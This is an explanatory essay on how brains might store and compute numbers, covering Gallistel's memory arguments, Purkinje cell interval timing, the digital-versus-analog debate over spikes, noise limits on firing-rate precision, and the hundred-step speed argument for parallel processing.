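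Gallistel also argues that synapses can't hold the numbers. The strength, or weight, of a synapse depends on many aspects of past experience, such as how often two events occurred together and how close in time they were, so no one can recover any single aspect from it. The receiving cell also can't work out the weight unless it knows the incoming signal, because the synapse's effect on the cell is the signal multiplied by the weight. An effect of 6 could mean a signal of 2 and a weight of 3 or the reverse. Loops of neurons that keep one another firing could hold a number, but Gallistel thinks they would use too much energy to store large amounts of information for months.

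### Networks that hold variables without addresses

The count of 10²⁰ rules out a brain with one state for every combination, but few people propose one. Ten groups of neurons, each able to hold 100 levels of activity, would represent the ten quantities as compactly as ten registers. *Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), a Brains blog review of the book, says much of the argument attacks a straw man, since most cognitive neuroscientists already think the brain represents things. It adds that no one has clearly shown that the mechanisms neuroscientists already accept are too weak to explain the abilities the book discusses.

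In *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant* (2014), the philosopher Christopher Mole describes Bernardet, Bermúdez i Badia and Verschure's model of how the ant navigates. The model has 5,151 neurons and 5,187 synapses, a plausible size for an insect with a few hundred thousand neurons. It has 36 cells for compass directions, 10 degrees apart. The cell for the ant's present heading fires at a rate proportional to the ant's speed, and each firing has a 5 per cent chance of switching on each cell in a column of 100 memory cells for that direction. Memory cells stay on once switched on, so the number of active cells in a column shows how far the ant has gone in that direction.

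The model finds the way home without trigonometry. Each of 36 output cells receives strong excitation from the column for its own direction, weaker excitation from neighbouring columns, and inhibition from the columns furthest away. The most active output cell gives the overall direction of the journey, and home is in the opposite direction. When Bernardet's group tested the model on the recorded paths of ants, its error was about 20 degrees, similar to that of the ants.

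The model has a limited range. Ten firings switch on about 40 of a column's 100 cells on average, and 20 firings switch on about 64, because some of the later firings reach cells that are already active. The count therefore stops being proportional to distance as the column fills. The recorded paths came from an experimental chamber, and a kilometre's run would need larger columns or a smaller chance of activation. Mole notes that enlarging the network adds relatively few neurons. The model also depends on cells that keep firing, which is reasonable for an hour but not for remembering through a winter where food is hidden, and Mole defends it only for the ant. He accepts that something like Gallistel's main claim must be right for more sophisticated kinds of thinking.

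The jay needs a network that stores its memories in weights. Nagle and colleagues set the birds beside a correlation matrix memory, a network that Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972 and that links one pattern to another. Suppose four units represent the place and two represent the food. The jay hides peanuts, (1, −1), in tray A, (1, −1, 1, −1), and worms, (1, 1), in tray B, (1, 1, −1, −1). As in the Hopfield network, each weight is the product of the two units' values, added up over the memories. The weights onto the first food unit are then 2, 0, 0 and −2, and those onto the second are 0, 2, −2 and 0. When the pattern for tray A comes in, the food units receive

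2(1) − 2(−1) = 4 and 2(−1) − 2(1) = −4

The signs are (1, −1), which is peanuts. Tray B gives 4 and 4, which is worms.

This network does much of what Gallistel and King ask for. It can store a memory after one event, reading a memory doesn't change the weights, and the pattern for the place works like an address. The food units need only the combined effect of the weights, so nothing has to recover them individually. The network also wouldn't need hundreds of millions of subtracting circuits. If it stored locations, all of them would appear on the same few output units, and a single circuit connected to those units could do every subtraction. Recall without interference requires at least as many place units as memories, but 30,000 units is a small number for a bird's brain.

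Capacity is not a strong objection to synapses either. Gallistel says that the brain's memory must pack gigabytes into cubic microns, which would rule out synapses, since a cubic micron of cortex contains fewer than one on average. The jay's memory for its caches doesn't require anything like that density. Ten quantities for each of 30,000 caches, at 7 bits each, come to 2.1 million bits. At one bit per synapse, about 350 mouse cortical neurons have enough synapses to store them. Even with a thousandfold allowance for errors and duplication, 350,000 neurons would be enough.

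The case now rests on a gap in the evidence. These models show that synapses could hold quantities in a usable form, but nobody has read a remembered distance or date out of an animal's synapses.

### Numbers written in molecules

*The physical basis of memory* (Gallistel, 2021) proposes that memories are stored in a molecule inside the neuron, perhaps RNA, the chemical relative of DNA that cells use to carry genetic messages. Each position in an RNA strand holds one of four nucleotides, so it can carry two bits. Cells already have a form of addressing. A protein called a transcription factor binds to a stretch of DNA next to a gene, and the cell then reads that gene. If the gene codes for another transcription factor, that protein switches on further genes, much as a computer's memory cell can contain the address of another cell. But this addressing finds inherited information, and for the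 proposal to work, neurons would also need a way to write new information during an animal's life.

Gallistel argues that storing numbers in RNA would be fast and use little energy. An ant with a one-millimetre step takes a million steps in a kilometre, and a number that large needs about 21 bits, or 11 nucleotides. Cells assemble RNA at 10 to 100 nucleotides a second. Adding each nucleotide uses about one molecule of ATP, the cell's energy supply, whereas sending one spike down an uninsulated axon and recycling its transmitter uses about 100 million. The energy argument holds even under the unfavourable assumption that the ant builds two new strands at every step, one for each coordinate. A kilometre would then use about 22 million ATP, less than a quarter of what one spike uses.

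Speed is a bigger difficulty. A million steps in an hour is about 280 a second, and one strand would take between a tenth of a second and just over a second to make. The ant would take 30 to 300 steps in that time, so the cell would have to build many strands at once, count steps in batches or alter an existing strand. Gallistel cites Hessameddin Akhlaghpour's theory that chemical reactions on RNA could compute anything a computer can. The theory describes a possible mechanism, but nobody has found neurons using RNA to store a number.

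Experiments have linked RNA to memory in a looser sense. In 2018, David Glanzman's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, extracted RNA from sea slugs that had received electric shocks and injected it into untrained ones, which then withdrew for longer when touched. The RNA transferred a general increase in sensitivity, which a change in gene activity could produce, rather than any particular fact. *Sketch of a novel approach to a neural model*, the 2026 position paper on states inside the neuron, also separates storage from transmission. It proposes that future models let the neuron's internal chemistry determine which signals are stored, with many leaving no trace, but it does not include an experiment.

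### A cell that learns an interval

The best experimental evidence for memory inside a cell comes from eyeblink conditioning. An experimenter gives an animal a neutral stimulus, such as a touch on the paw, and follows it after a fixed delay with a threat to the eye. After enough repetitions, the animal responds to the touch by closing its eye when the threat is due, so it has learned a quantity, the length of the delay.

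Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellar cortex at the back of the brain, control this blink. They fire spontaneously 40 to 80 times a second and inhibit the cells they contact, so a pause in their firing releases the blink. Each cell receives about 200,000 thin parallel fibres, which carry the neutral stimulus, and a single climbing fibre, which carries the threat. After training, the neutral stimulus makes the cell pause, and the pause ends around the time the threat is due.

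The usual explanation is that the timing comes from the network. Different parallel fibres become active at different moments after the touch, and the climbing fibre's signal weakens only the synapses active when it arrives. *A spiking network model for passage-of-time representation in the cerebellum* simulates this with a delay of 500 milliseconds, and the model cell's firing gradually falls around that time. *Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning* (2024) describes the same kind of mechanism. The researchers stimulated the Purkinje cells of mice with light in place of the threat, and the learned blink moved later when they lengthened the delay from 200 to 400 milliseconds.

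In *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014), Fredrik Johansson and colleagues at Lund University removed the network's timing signal. They used ferrets whose forebrains they had surgically disconnected, and sent an even train of pulses through the parallel fibres with an electrode, so that no fibre marked the moment when the threat was due. The Purkinje cells still learned a correctly timed pause, even when a drug blocked the inhibitory cells nearby. The team concluded that the timing mechanism is inside the Purkinje cell. A follow-up, *Activation of a Temporal Memory in Purkinje Cells by the mGluR7 Receptor*, reports that drugs against one type of glutamate receptor, mGlu7, abolished the pause, while drugs against other glutamate receptors had no significant effect.

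In *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (2022), Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues reanalysed the recordings one trial at a time. An engram is the physical trace of a memory. Their largest set had 106 cells from 54 ferrets, trained with delays from 150 to 450 milliseconds. Most pauses were a single, unusually long gap between two spikes. They began abruptly, and they started and ended later in cells trained with longer delays. In nine cells trained with a 150-millisecond delay, the pulses continued for 300 milliseconds, but firing resumed well before they stopped. The pause was also the same length whether the stimulation lasted 20 milliseconds or several hundred.

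That independence from the input is hard to explain with weights alone, because changing a weight alters the size of each pulse's effect but doesn't supply a clock. This conclusion assumes that the Purkinje cell receives only the pulses that the electrode sends. Electrical stimulation also sends spikes backwards along the fibres, and these might excite other cells that provide the timing. Gallistel and colleagues reply that there is no suitable anatomical route and that inhibitory cells can't explain the effect of blocking mGlu7, but their reply also relies partly on the fact that nobody has observed cells with the necessary timing.

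Even if the interval is stored inside the cell, it may be stored at the synapse. The mGlu7 receptor sits at synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells. Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021), in *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses*, propose that chemistry at each synapse records the interval. A synapse would then hold a duration as well as a strength, and synaptic and molecular memory would not be strict alternatives.

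Later reviews are more cautious than the 2014 paper. *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time*, from April 2026, lists both the network's varied delays and the Purkinje cell's learned pauses as mechanisms of timing. In *Purkinje cells in eyeblink conditioning*, Gornov, Moulin and colleagues (2026) examined 74 animal studies and found no support for a single mechanism, but a well-timed pause developed whenever the recorded cells were in the right part of the cerebellum and the threat signal reached them. The pause is therefore well established, though how it arises is still uncertain. They also warn that much of the support for particular mechanisms comes from a few specialised laboratories. This warning comes partly from the group behind the original result, since Johansson co-wrote the review.

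### Evidence for synapses, and a test between the views

The most direct evidence for synaptic storage comes from experiments that change synapses and look for a change in memory. In 2014, Roberto Malinow's group at the University of California, San Diego, used light to stimulate nerve fibres running to the amygdala, a structure involved in fear, and trained rats to fear that stimulation. Stimulation that weakened the fibres' synapses removed the fear response, and stimulation that strengthened them restored it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the memory depends on the strength of those synapses. A defender of molecular memory can reply that weakening the synapses only cut off access to a memory stored elsewhere, much as unplugging a computer's screen hides its files without deleting them.

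There is evidence for that reply. *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* cites studies of sea slugs and of mouse hippocampal cells in which long-term memory did not always depend on lasting changes in synaptic strength. In the mouse work, from Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT, a drug given after training left the animals apparently unable to remember, but using light to activate the cells involved in learning brought the memory back. The group attributed the surviving memory to the pattern of connections between those cells, which would mean that the memory is still in the wiring but doesn't depend on the strength of each connection.

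A decisive experiment would create a memory instead of disrupting one. For the Purkinje cell, Gallistel and colleagues propose finding the molecular change that represents a particular delay, producing it artificially, and checking whether it predicts the length of the pause. In an untrained cell, a change representing 300 milliseconds should make an even train of pulses produce a pause of corresponding length. If the memory is in the synaptic weights, that change should have no such effect, and altering the weights should produce a timed pause only when the incoming fibres supply the timing. The experiment would require altering the cell and recording its firing in the same animal, and Gornov and colleagues found only three studies out of 74 that combined an intervention with direct measurement of Purkinje cells.

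A positive result would still leave Gallistel and King's larger claim open. As far as the recordings show, a Purkinje cell uses its stored interval only to time a pause. A computer can copy a number from memory and use it in any calculation, and a jay seems able to do something similar with the time it hid its worms. To show that neurons store numbers in this way, an experimenter would have to write a value into a cell and find the animal using it in a calculation it had not been trained to do.

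## Whether neural signals are digital, analog or neither

Wherever the brain stores a number, such as the delay before a blink or the distance home, cells can pass it on only through the signals they send one another. A computer passes numbers as strings of binary digits. A spike resembles a binary digit because it either happens or doesn't, but the number may be encoded in how often spikes occur or exactly when. People have argued since the 1940s about whether this makes neural signals digital, analog or something else, partly because they use the two words differently.

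### What the words can mean

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, "digital" in this debate usually describes a system that works on strings of elements from a finite alphabet, such as 0 and 1. If two strings of the same length differ, they differ in at least one element, whereas two triangles can differ in size by any amount, however small.

"Analog" has at least two meanings. Most people use it for anything continuous, which is why Quanta Magazine's *What Is Analog Computing?* counts the slide rule as analog but not the abacus, which has separate beads. Even this meaning is ambiguous, because a system can be continuous in its values, in time or in both. According to *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023), the units of an artificial neural network have continuous values but change in discrete steps.

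Corey Maley, a philosopher at Purdue University, thinks a representation is analog when its magnitude varies with the quantity it represents, whether smoothly or in jumps. Maley compares two thermometers that both read 29 degrees. The digital one displays a 2 and a 9, and the 2 means twenty because of its position. The analog one has a column of liquid 29 units high. A digital computer holds 29 as five voltages that stand for the binary digits 11101, while an analog computer can hold it as 29 volts. Maley (2018), in *Analog Computation in Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives the example of a watch whose hands tick but are still analog, because their angle grows as time passes.

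It helps to keep "analog" for Maley's meaning and say "continuous" for the other.

| Signal | Possible values | When it can change | What carries the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits on a computer's data bus | Two | At clock ticks | Which digit is in which position |
| Liquid in a thermometer | Continuous | At any moment | Its height |
| Second hand of a ticking watch | Sixty positions | Once a second | Its angle |
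| A neuron's membrane potential | Continuous | At any moment | Its size |
| A spike train | Spike or no spike | At any moment | Disputed |

### Von Neumann's mixed machine

In *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), von Neumann called the nervous system "prima facie" digital. A pulse can stand for 1 and its absence for 0, and simple neurons can act as logic gates, as in McCulloch and Pitts's model. But he added that two pulses count as simultaneous if they arrive within a short period that has no sharp end, and that the position of the active synapses may matter as well as their number. He wrote that these complications might have no function or might make the system partly analog.

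Von Neumann also noticed that a signal can change from digital to analog and back on its way through the body. Spikes make a muscle contract or a gland release a chemical, and the amount of contraction or chemical is an analog quantity. Receptors sense that quantity and send out spikes again.

In a foreword to the book's second edition, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland describe the brain as a "massively parallel analog machine". Understanding Society's *Von Neumann on the brain* objects that this is more their view than von Neumann's, and the book's text supports the objection. Von Neumann thought the nervous system was probably mainly digital and that any analog effects would make it a mixed system.

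Von Neumann thought that the nervous system handles numbers in an unfamiliar way. A receptor cell fires faster under a strong stimulus than under a weak one, usually at 50 to 200 pulses a second. In the half of *The Computer and the Brain* on computers, he describes an engineering equivalent, the pulse density system, in which the average rate of pulses on a wire represents a number. Merging two trains of pulses adds their numbers. A circuit can turn the rate into a voltage by letting each pulse put a fixed charge on a capacitor that slowly leaks. A neuron's membrane does much the same. If each incoming spike adds 1 millivolt and the time constant is 20 milliseconds, 50 spikes a second hold the membrane 1 millivolt above rest on average, and 100 hold it 2 millivolts above.

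Von Neumann estimated that this system is precise to only two or three decimal places, or between one part in 100 and one in 1,000. Later commentators often round this to about 1 per cent. Computers of his day worked to ten or twelve decimal places, and they needed that precision because a long calculation can magnify early errors. If every step enlarges an existing error by 5 per cent, an error of 1 per cent reaches about 2 per cent after 14 steps and about 10 per cent after 47, and 425 steps multiply it by about a billion. Von Neumann inferred that the brain's calculations can't involve many steps in a row, and noted that the retina reorganises an image across only three successive synapses.

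In exchange, the system tolerates faults. The number 150 in binary is 10010110, and losing the first 1 changes it to 22, whereas a train of 150 spikes that loses one still gives 149.

### Spikes as binary digits

The older view that neural signals are digital starts from the all-or-none spike, as McCulloch and Pitts did in 1943. It also has to assume that time comes in steps of one synaptic delay, as they did for convenience. In *The Computational Theory of Cognition*, on the Brains Blog, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini observes that it took a few such assumptions to treat networks of neurons as digital devices.

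A spike train gives a particular string of bits only if time is divided into steps of a fixed length. Suppose a neuron fires at 3, 7 and 13 milliseconds. With 5-millisecond steps, its first 15 milliseconds give 111. With 2-millisecond steps, the first 14 give 0101001. A computer's clock sets the step length, but a neuron has no such clock, and the cells that receive its spikes don't sort them into steps.

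Firing rates are a further problem for this reading. Three spikes can be arranged in ten time slots in 120 ways, each of which would be a different number in binary. But a receiving cell that responds to the firing rate treats nearly all of them alike.

McCulloch wrote that neurons can serve as relays for all-or-none impulses, but that this fact "says nothing of coding", a question he left until the brain's organisation was better understood. The digital description therefore fits how a spike travels, since the axon regenerates the pulse at full size along its length, but it doesn't settle what information the spikes carry.

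### A kind of its own

In 2013 Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argued that neural computation is neither digital nor analog. Piccinini sets out the argument in another Brains Blog post, *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*. Neural computation depends on the frequency of spikes or on their fairly exact timing, and neither is a feature of digital signals. Spikes are also mostly all-or-none events, whereas analog signals, in his sense, are continuous. He concludes that neural computation is a kind of its own, though he allows that some neural processes might turn out to be digital, or nearly so.

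Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, adds that neurons can be more or less synchronised. Suppose spikes from cells A, B and C take 5, 3 and 1 milliseconds to reach a fourth cell, and each spike raises that cell's voltage by 1 millivolt, which then decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. If A fires at 0, B at 2 and C at 4 milliseconds, the spikes arrive together and raise the voltage by 3 millivolts. If A fires a millisecond late, the peak is 2.9 millivolts. If the order is reversed, with C firing at 0, B at 2 and A at 4 milliseconds, the peak is about 2.5 millivolts.

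Voltages are continuous in both computer chips and neurons, but a chip's clock gives them time to settle, so small delays don't affect the result. In a neuron, every delay changes the voltage slightly, which can determine whether a cell close to threshold fires.

A reader of the blog post complained that "sui generis" tells us only what neural computation is not. Piccinini replied that mathematical theories of it exist and differ from the theories of digital and analog computers. But engineers have also built signals with the same mixture of properties, such as von Neumann's pulse density system. *Investigation of Energy-Efficient Hybrid Analog/Digital Approximate Computation in Continuous Time* describes two chips that solve differential equations partly with signals whose levels are digital but can change at any moment, so the intervals between changes carry information. Piccinini could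 class these signals with neural ones as a third kind, but that kind would not be unique to brains.

Whether neural signals are digital matters for theories of thought. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like strings of symbols in something like a computer's architecture. Piccinini argues in a 2025 paper that if neurons don't process strings of digits, Fodor's proposal is wrong, though some human thought may still have a structure resembling natural language. Defenders of Fodor usually reply that neuroscientific evidence only shows how the brain implements the symbols. Piccinini answers that a system can follow an algorithm only if its parts can process the symbols involved, so evidence about the parts is also evidence about which algorithms the system can follow.

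According to *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation*, on the Brains Blog, Piccinini knows of no refutation of the 2013 argument, and informed writers more or less agree that neural computation in general is not digital. They disagree more about whether it is analog.

### Magnitudes that represent magnitudes

Maley's case rests on examples such as the ear of the noctuid moth, which bats hunt by echolocation. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, describes a neuron in the moth's ear that fires faster when a bat's cries are louder, so its firing rate represents how close the bat is. A higher rate means a closer bat, much as a higher column of liquid in a thermometer means a higher temperature. Maley does not think it matters that the rate consists of separate spikes.

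Piccinini accepts this conclusion, given Maley's definition, so the two agree on how neurons use firing rates but differ on how to define "analog." Maley's definition has the advantage of putting brains in an existing category, alongside the analog computers that engineers used for decades.

Graded signalling also suits his definition. Electrical synapses, for example, can pass on voltages of any size. The textbook rule that a spike's shape carries no information also has exceptions. In some cells of the cortex, cerebellum and hippocampus, the voltage before a spike changes the spike's shape or its effect on the next cell. Piccinini's word "mostly" allows for such cases, but they are hard to reconcile with the digital interpretation, which requires every 1 to count the same.

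The evidence from spike timing is mixed. A sound from one side reaches the nearer ear up to about two-thirds of a millisecond before the other, and the brain uses the difference in spike arrival times to locate the sound. This difference grows as the source moves sideways, so it is an analog signal.

Patterns of spikes across several cells are harder to classify. *Precise spiking motifs in neurobiological and neuromorphic data* (2024) reviews evidence that precisely timed spikes matter to how neural networks work. If cells firing in the order A, B, C stood for one smell and C, B, A for another, no magnitude would rise or fall with what the pattern represents. The order would carry the content, which sounds digital, but the exact intervals between spikes would matter too. Piccinini's "neither" seems the better description of such a signal, and Maley allows that neural computations may be "something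 else entirely".

His definition applies only to things that represent something. Sweating also increases with temperature, but few people would say that sweat computes anything. Excluding it requires an account of representation, and Maley concedes that nobody has a complete one. Piccinini tries to define computation without representation, but this raises a different problem about the physical medium, discussed below.

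### How precisely spikes can carry a number

Whether a firing rate is called digital or analog, another cell can read it with only limited accuracy. Von Neumann assumed nearly regular pulses, so that a count would be wrong by about one pulse at most, and 100 pulses would give a precision of 1 per cent. Cortical neurons fire much less regularly. The standard simple model of their firing is the Poisson process, in which earlier spikes don't affect the chance of the next.

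In a Poisson process the spike count over any period has an average *N* and a variance that is also *N*, so it typically strays from the average by the square root of *N*. The relative error is

error = √*N* / *N* = 1/√*N*

A cell that fires 50 times a second produces an average of 5 spikes in 100 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, or 45 per cent of the mean. It produces exactly 5 spikes about one time in six. A cell that fires 30 times a second does so about one time in ten, and a cell that fires 80 times a second does so nearly as often. Another cell that has to respond within 100 milliseconds can hardly distinguish these firing rates from one cell's spike count.

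Adding up the spikes of many cells reduces the error. If 400 such cells encode the same number and vary independently, they produce 2,000 spikes in 100 milliseconds, give or take about 45, which is an error of a little over 2 per cent. Halving that error requires four times as many spikes, either from 1,600 cells in the same time or from the same 400 cells over 400 milliseconds.

Making a binary number more precise takes far fewer extra resources, because each added digit doubles the number of values a string can represent. The table compares the two at the same relative precision, assuming cells that fire 50 spikes a second and are read for 100 milliseconds.

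| Precision | Binary digits | Random spikes | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 4 | 2 | 16 | 3 |
| 1 part in 16 | 4 | 256 | 51 |
| 1 part in 64 | 6 | 4,096 | 819 |
| 1 part in 256 | 8 | 65,536 | 13,107 |
| 1 part in 65,536 | 16 | 4.3 billion | 860 million |

Real neurons differ from the model in ways that both lower and raise the error. The pause after each spike makes trains a little more regular than a Poisson process, which lowers it. But neighbouring cells share some of their inputs, so their counts tend to be too high or too low together. If every pair of counts had a correlation of 0.1, adding up the spikes of 400 cells would leave an error of about 14 per cent instead of 2, and adding more cells would barely reduce it. A network that weighted cells differently, instead of simply adding their spikes, might avoid some of this shared error.

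Time also limits the precision of a firing rate. Even if a neuron fired perfectly regular pulses at 200 a second, another cell would have to count them for five seconds to read the rate to one part in 1,000, von Neumann's upper figure. Most animals have to decide faster than that, so a single neuron's rate is usually much less precise than he suggested.

### Analog steps with digital repair

Spikes are an inefficient way to be precise, but the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar explained why the most efficient solution may be a mixture of analog and digital signals rather than digital signals alone. In electronics, analog circuits can do some arithmetic with very little hardware. Two currents that flow into the same wire add up because charge is conserved, so one wire can add two numbers to 8-bit precision (one part in 256). Sarpeshkar's patent *Analog computation device using separated analog signals*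 compares this with the 224 transistors in a typical digital adder.

The analog advantage disappears as precision rises. Going from 8 to 16 bits only about doubles the power or area a digital adder needs. The analog circuit has to become 256 times as precise, and because its error falls with the square root of the power or area used, it needs nearly 256², or about 65,000, times as much. An article in ACM Queue gives the same rule for precise analog circuits, in which halving the noise takes four times the power. The table of spikes above also follows this rule.

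Noise also builds up when one analog step feeds another. A digital circuit avoids this by restoring each voltage to the level for 0 or 1 at every step. Sarpeshkar proposes that analog circuits do the arithmetic at low precision and restore their signals in the same way every few steps.

Suppose a signal has four permitted levels, 0, 1, 2 and 3 volts, and each analog step adds random noise of about 0.1 volts. After 30 steps the typical noise is 0.1 × √30, or about 0.55 volts, and a signal that should be at 2 volts is closer to another level about 36 per cent of the time. If a circuit instead moves the signal to the nearest level after every third step, the typical noise reaches only about 0.17 volts before each repair. The chance of a mistake is then about 0.4 per cent at each repair and 4 per cent over all ten. Repairing the signal after every step would make mistakes rarer but would need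 three times as many repair circuits.

Restoration destroys any detail between the levels, so a number needs several wires. With four levels per wire, for example, four wires could carry the number 150 as its base-4 digits, 2112. When one wire's total overflows, the circuit sends a carry to the neighbouring wire. In one of Sarpeshkar's designs, charge builds up on a capacitor until it reaches a threshold. The circuit then sends a pulse to the neighbouring capacitor and resets. An integrate-and-fire neuron works the same way, except that its charge leaks.

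Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, concludes that computation is most efficient when it mixes analog and digital signals and spreads the work over many wires, each with only moderate precision. He thinks the brain probably works this way, which would help explain how it runs on 12 watts. Neurons fit this scheme reasonably well, since currents add up in the dendrites and cell body without any adder, and the axon turns the result into pulses that don't weaken with distance. Chklovskii and Soudry, in *Neuronal Spike Generation Mechanism as an Oversampling, Noise-shaping A-to-D Converter*, hypothesize that the neuron converts its summed input current into spikes from which receiving cells can recover the current by simple filtering. The timing of the spikes is about ten times finer than the changes in current that the dendrites let through, and such a converter needs that extra precision.

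The fit is incomplete, though, because a spike restores the height of the pulse but not the rate or timing that carries the number. Spiking does not round a rate of 47 spikes a second to 50, so noise in the rate passes to the next cell. Networks may do the rounding instead. A Hopfield network restores a signal to the nearest of several permitted states when it recovers a stored pattern from a damaged one, and the entorhinal cells that settle at a handful of steady firing rates might do so individually. It is unknown whether the brain restores signals at the points Sarpeshkar's calculation would suggest, because his argument extrapolates from electronics.

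Noise also weakens one common argument that a digital computer could not simulate an analog brain. A continuous voltage has infinitely many possible values, but if noise blurs it by 2 per cent of its range, only about 50 can be told apart. Six binary digits, which have 64 combinations, are enough to represent them, and any further digits would mostly reproduce noise.

### Whether the medium can be left out

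A program can run on vacuum tubes or silicon because only the pattern of its digits matters. Piccinini holds that all computation is independent of its medium in this way. A post on the Brains Blog defends the claim with the example of Morse code, which works in any medium that allows short signals, long signals and pauses. A firing rate seems equally independent of its medium, since 50 events a second could be spikes, clicks or flashes.

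Maley disagrees, at least for analog computation, in which the number is a physical magnitude and the operation is a physical process acting on it. In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (2023), he criticizes Piccinini's broader definition using the example of a lawn sprinkler. Piccinini says a computing mechanism follows a rule from inputs and internal states to outputs. A sprinkler does too, since the water pressure and the nozzle's position determine where the water goes. The requirement of medium independence is supposed to exclude sprinklers.

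But Maley argues that a physical mechanism can only follow rules about physical things, such as a voltage between 4.5 and 5.5 volts. Engineers have decided that this range counts as a 1 in their computers. Nobody made such a decision for neurons, so anyone who describes them without reference to a physical medium is already assuming that they compute.

A separate argument is based on energy use. According to *The case against medium independence* (2024), on the Brains Blog, a system that ignores most of its medium's properties wastes some of its capacity to process information, and animals have too little energy to spare for that. The post relies on Sarpeshkar's comparison of analog and digital circuits. This is a good reason to expect neurons to use whatever their membranes and chemistry can do, but it doesn't show that the same computation couldn't run on something else. Some analog computers,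 for example, added numbers with rotating parts, and others used voltages.

In the later paper *Analog synthetic biology* (2014), Sarpeshkar applies the precision argument to reactions inside living cells, where small numbers of molecules cause random variation. He again finds that analog methods need fewer resources than digital ones, even at fairly high precision. He also reports that very similar equations describe currents in certain transistors and flows of molecules in chemical reactions. An engineer could therefore move some analog computations from a cell to a chip without first converting them to digits. The relation between the magnitudes would stay the same, but the speed, noise and energy use would be those of the chip.

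## Many slow units working at once

A 3-gigahertz processor core goes through three billion clock cycles a second and works on a handful of instructions at a time. A neuron needs several milliseconds to collect its inputs and send a spike to the next cell. In the time a person takes to recognise a face, a signal can pass through only a short chain of neurons. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so it can compensate for their slowness by using many at once, provided that the work can be divided.

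### The hundred-step rule

In 1982 Feldman and Ballard, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, complained that cognitive scientists had modelled the mind almost entirely on serial computers, which do one thing after another. They proposed networks of many simple units instead, and a large part of their argument was about speed. If a person makes a judgement in half a second and each neuron takes about 5 milliseconds to respond, the longest possible chain of neurons, each waiting for the one before, has 500/5 = 100 steps. A program that makes the same judgement with a million instructions in a row can't describe what the brain does.

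Yudkowsky's version of the rule in *Cached Thoughts* sets no limit on parallel work within the hundred steps, but the number of cells is also limited. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* points out that each eye has more than a million ganglion cells, which send the image to the brain. A million points form about 500 billion pairs, so a brain with one unit for the line between each pair would need almost six times as many neurons as people have. Any method of seeing whose number of units grows with the square of the number of inputs fails for the same reason.

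One objection, from a University of Hong Kong teaching page, is that the number of steps depends on what counts as one step. Pressing a "print" button is a single step for the user and a great many for the computer. A hundred steps can indeed contain a great deal of work. If one cortical neuron does as much as the five-to-eight-layer artificial networks that copied simulated cells, a chain of a hundred neurons could match several hundred layers of simple units. But Feldman and Ballard's step is a physical event, in which one cell's output reaches another and changes it, and describing it differently doesn't make it faster.

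### How long recognition takes

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot timed a fairly hard judgement in *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996). They showed viewers photographs they had never seen before, each for 20 milliseconds, and asked them to respond only if the picture contained an animal. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a difference between trials with and without an animal about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

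That signal might have reflected only some visual difference between animal pictures and the rest. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* (VanRullen, 2008) describes an experiment that tested this by having people look for animals in some blocks of trials and vehicles in others, so that the same animal photograph was sometimes a target and sometimes not. The brain's responses to the photograph in these two roles still diverged at about 150 milliseconds. When people are shown two pictures, their eyes can move towards the correct one even sooner, at about 120 milliseconds. Since it takes at least 20 milliseconds to start moving the eyes, the viewer has chosen a side within about 100.

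Button presses are slower because they include the time to move a finger. Later papers give different times for the fastest presses in the 1996 experiment. *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* gives 250 milliseconds, and *Differential Visual Processing of Animal Images, with and without Conscious Awareness* gives 390. Both are under the 500 milliseconds that a hundred steps of 5 milliseconds would take.

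Anatomy suggests that the real number of steps is much smaller. According to VanRullen, up to ten synaptic stages separate the retina from the high-level visual cells that respond to particular kinds of object. In monkeys, those cells begin to respond after about 100 milliseconds. That leaves about 10 milliseconds per stage, in which most neurons can fire at most once, so a receiving cell has no time to measure a firing rate. It could instead use the order of the spikes, because strongly driven cells fire sooner, as in the integrate-and-fire model. VanRullen's group built a four-layer network in which each unit could fire only one spike, and it found faces in cluttered photographs about as well as the best software of its day. The group set the network's connections by hand, though later versions learned them.

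An experiment with letters suggests that the signal passes through in one direction without waiting for feedback. People had to respond quickly to a P and ignore a B or an R. On some trials a P appeared for 26 milliseconds, and then a B or an R replaced it for another 26. The viewers were aware only of the second letter, but for about 25 milliseconds after correct responses first appeared, they responded as if they had seen only the P, because information about the second letter had not yet arrived. Their responses took another 100 milliseconds or so to match what they consciously saw, so awareness probably needs signals that travel back as well as forward.

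These experiments may overstate how quickly people recognise things. *Top-down modulation of visual processing and knowledge after 250 ms* argues that viewers know the category in advance, so their visual systems are ready to pick up its typical features. A match at 120 to 150 milliseconds could trigger a response before the viewer has identified the object. VanRullen's blocks of animals and vehicles are open to the same objection, because people knew their target there too. Even if identification takes 250 milliseconds or a little longer, that allows only about 50 steps of 5 milliseconds, so the argument for parallel work is unaffected.

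### Delays and the missing clock

The clock in a processor is a voltage that rises and falls at a fixed rate, and registers accept new values only at set points in that cycle. Von Neumann built this idea into the EDVAC report by treating every element's delay as the same unit of time. He knew that this did not suit nerves. *Revising the classic computing paradigm and its technological implementations* (Végh, 2020) quotes him as writing that signals in the nervous system can take longer to travel along an axon than to cross a synapse, so ignoring the travel time would be "unsound". He could ignore it with vacuum tubes because a tube took about a microsecond to respond, and an electrical signal covers 300 metres in that time.

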